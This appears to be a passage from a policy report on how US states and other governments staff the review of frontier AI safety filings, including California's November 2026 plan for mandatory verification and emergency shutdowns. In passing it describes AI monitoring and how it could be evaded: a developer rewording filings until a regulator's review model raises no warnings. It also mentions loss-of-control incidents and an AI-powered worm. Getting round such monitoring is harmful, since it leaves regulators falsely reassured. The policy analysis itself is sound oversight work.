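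Lowering the reporting threshold would increase the number of reports an agency has to read. Reports on OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control alone would keep two analysts busy for more than a year. A legislature that lowers the threshold should add staff to read the reports in the same bill, or let companies report minor cases together in a monthly table with one line per case. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for extending reporting beyond frontier models. They point out that University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No large developer would have to report such a worm, but a reporting system that covered it would receive reports about thousands of businesses and need a much larger office.

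#### One report for several authorities

A large developer will soon owe similar quarterly documents to California and New York. If each state spends 20 hours on each of 32 summaries, the second state's review takes 640 hours and may add little. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law helps because it lets DIGIT share both incident reports and risk assessments with other authorities, but California's sharing clause doesn't cover the summaries.

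Sharing a channel could let one intrusion expose every state's copies, and each office might assume that another had read them. The states would have to agree on a lead reader for each company and record what that person found. They should also keep their own deadlines until someone has shown that the shared channel delivers on time. SB 53's clause on equivalent federal rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces, could also lead to a single national report.

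### Letting AI systems read first

A language model can read a 50-page summary in under a minute, compare it with the company's published framework and list the missing tests. This would cost at most a few dollars per document. None of the four recipients is publicly known to use a language model for this work, so there are no measured error rates for AI filings.

Financial supervisors offer only limited evidence about using software to review AI disclosures. FinCEN's database lets investigators search far more bank reports than anyone could read, with some false matches. But searching for a name is much simpler than judging whether a developer tested its model properly, and an AI model reviewing disclosures will make different mistakes from a name search.

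Suppose 32 summaries contain 1,600 checkable statements, 40 of them seriously misleading. The software catches 90% of the misleading statements and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so it produces 36 correct warnings and 78 false ones. Staff would need 57 hours to check all 114 at half an hour each, compared with 640 hours to read everything. But they would not see the four misleading statements that the software missed, and one of those might be the most important of the year.

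If the developer knows which model the agency uses, it could also run its draft through the same model and reword the text until no warnings appear. If this cut the detection rate to 50%, the software would miss 20 misleading statements. The agency would see fewer warnings and think the filings had improved.

#### Using a filer's own model

The companies that file disclosures also make the strongest models. An agency that pasted Anthropic's confidential summary into OpenAI's chatbot would be sending information about one company's weaknesses to a competitor. The agency could avoid that leak by using each company's own model to review its filing, but that model may share blind spots with the one the filing describes, and the developer controls how it answers.

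METR's investigation of OpenAI shows how hard this is to avoid. According to The Next Web, METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. No public evidence shows that this distorted the findings, and METR may have had good reasons to choose that model. The cost, $400,000, is almost two-thirds of Cal OES's annual funding for AI work. Reading quarterly summaries will cost less, but searching the logs of a major incident can cost that much.

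A small agency could run an openly available model on its own computer, with no network connection. The results would be somewhat weaker, but the agency would not have to show the filings to outsiders or ask a developer for free credits. It should keep its instructions to the model secret and change them often. Staff should also read a random sample of filings in full, and insert known flaws into old documents to see how many the model finds. With these safeguards, the model is useful for deciding what to read first, but no agency should let it decide that a filing needs no human reader.

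### What California proposed in November 2026

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four subjects: embedding verifiers in large developers' offices, having them check the documents developers must produce, a verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The agency had to consult Cal OES. The order gave neither agency any staff or money.

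The result, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) gives its length as 85 pages. The plan would replace the voluntary use of auditors with mandatory checks throughout training, development and use, against standards that the state sets. The state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. According to CalMatters, the plan also says officials should consider assigning evaluations themselves. In one of the reactions that Newsom's office chose to publish in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the plan but observed that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. That decision will largely determine how independent the verifiers are.

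The plan would give Cal OES much more to do. After every emergency shutdown of a model, it would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An investigation that took 1,500 hours would occupy both of its AI employees for six months. The verifiers would also send state regulators their unredacted findings, which would be much more useful than the developers' own summaries if regulators had staff to read them. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

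More companies might have to file, too. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed a proposal to treat a company as a large developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap, since a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a dangerous model. But each such company would add at least four summaries a year under the default schedule.

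Recommendations alone cannot create posts or spend public money. CalMatters mentions one new source of revenue, a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which the plan would spend on CalCompute, a public computing service. With eight developers each paying $1.8 million for audits, a 5% surcharge would raise $720,000 a year, more than Cal OES now gets for its AI work. The Legislature could reasonably use that money first to fund the people who have to read the audits.

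All of this needs legislation. The state currently has no power to order such a shutdown. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and an ordinary bill that passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. AVERI wants a special session so the state can act sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his published statement doesn't mention money for Cal OES.

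### Should the duty or the readers come first?

There is a good case for requiring filings before building an office to read them. Legislators find it hard to fund staff to read documents that do not exist yet, and nobody can say how many hours it takes to review a summary until some have arrived. An office that had spent two years hiring for the risks of 2024 might also have recruited the wrong people to deal with the break-ins of 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53.

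Different governments have tried each order:

| Place | Staff | Duty to file |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | From 2023 | None to the AI Security Institute |
| New York | First full-time hire in September 2026 | From January 2027 |
| European Union | More than 140 by spring 2026, about 40 more jobs during 2027 | From August 2025 |
| California | Two funded positions from July 2026 | From January 2026 |

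Britain has built expertise without filings, but its legislature has still not given the institute a right to them. In California, filings did bring in some money, but it came six months late and paid for two people. New York's sequence looks the most sensible because a few staff arrive shortly before the first documents and can write the forms, set up secure storage and find outside experts before they have filings to read.

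The law should set a fixed date for the first filings, pay for three or four specialists starting six months earlier, and raise developers' fees automatically if the workload grows. If the duty to file began only once the office was fully staffed, opponents could block the law by refusing to fund the office. After a year the office would know how long a filing takes to review and how often it leads to questions, and legislators could use those figures to set the next budget. New duties, such as reporting every loss of control, should start only when that budget does.

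#### Would a stronger office slow development or serve the companies?

Reading a filing delays developers only in China, where a launch has to wait for the review. Shutdown orders and mandatory checks during training could also slow a developer, and supporters of the November plan should admit that. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often officials are right, so an office with these powers needs better readers than one that only collects summaries.

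The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* also warns that many state emergency laws let a governor suspend rules and take private property, and define a disaster broadly enough to include a frightening piece of AI news. Cato wants an objective trigger for those powers and does not think a laboratory's internal warning should be enough without independent scrutiny. The November plan partly meets this concern by requiring compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, requiring the least restrictive measure that works, and letting developers challenge an order in court. But independent scrutiny also requires someone outside the company who can examine the warning within hours, and a state with no technical staff would have to act on the company's word or wait.

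No measure fully prevents capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. People with the right skills move between developers and the bodies that oversee them. Of those who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report about SB 53, Michael Chen went to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI. A ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts. It would do less harm to bar officials from handling a recent employer's filings and to require the office to publish how many filings it read, questioned and acted on.

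Keeping the office small would not protect it either. Two generalists who cannot follow a technical argument have to accept the developer's explanation, much as SEC staff accepted Madoff's. An engineer who hopes to work for that developer can at least tell when the explanation is wrong, and if the office records her questions, an auditor can later check whether she challenged it.
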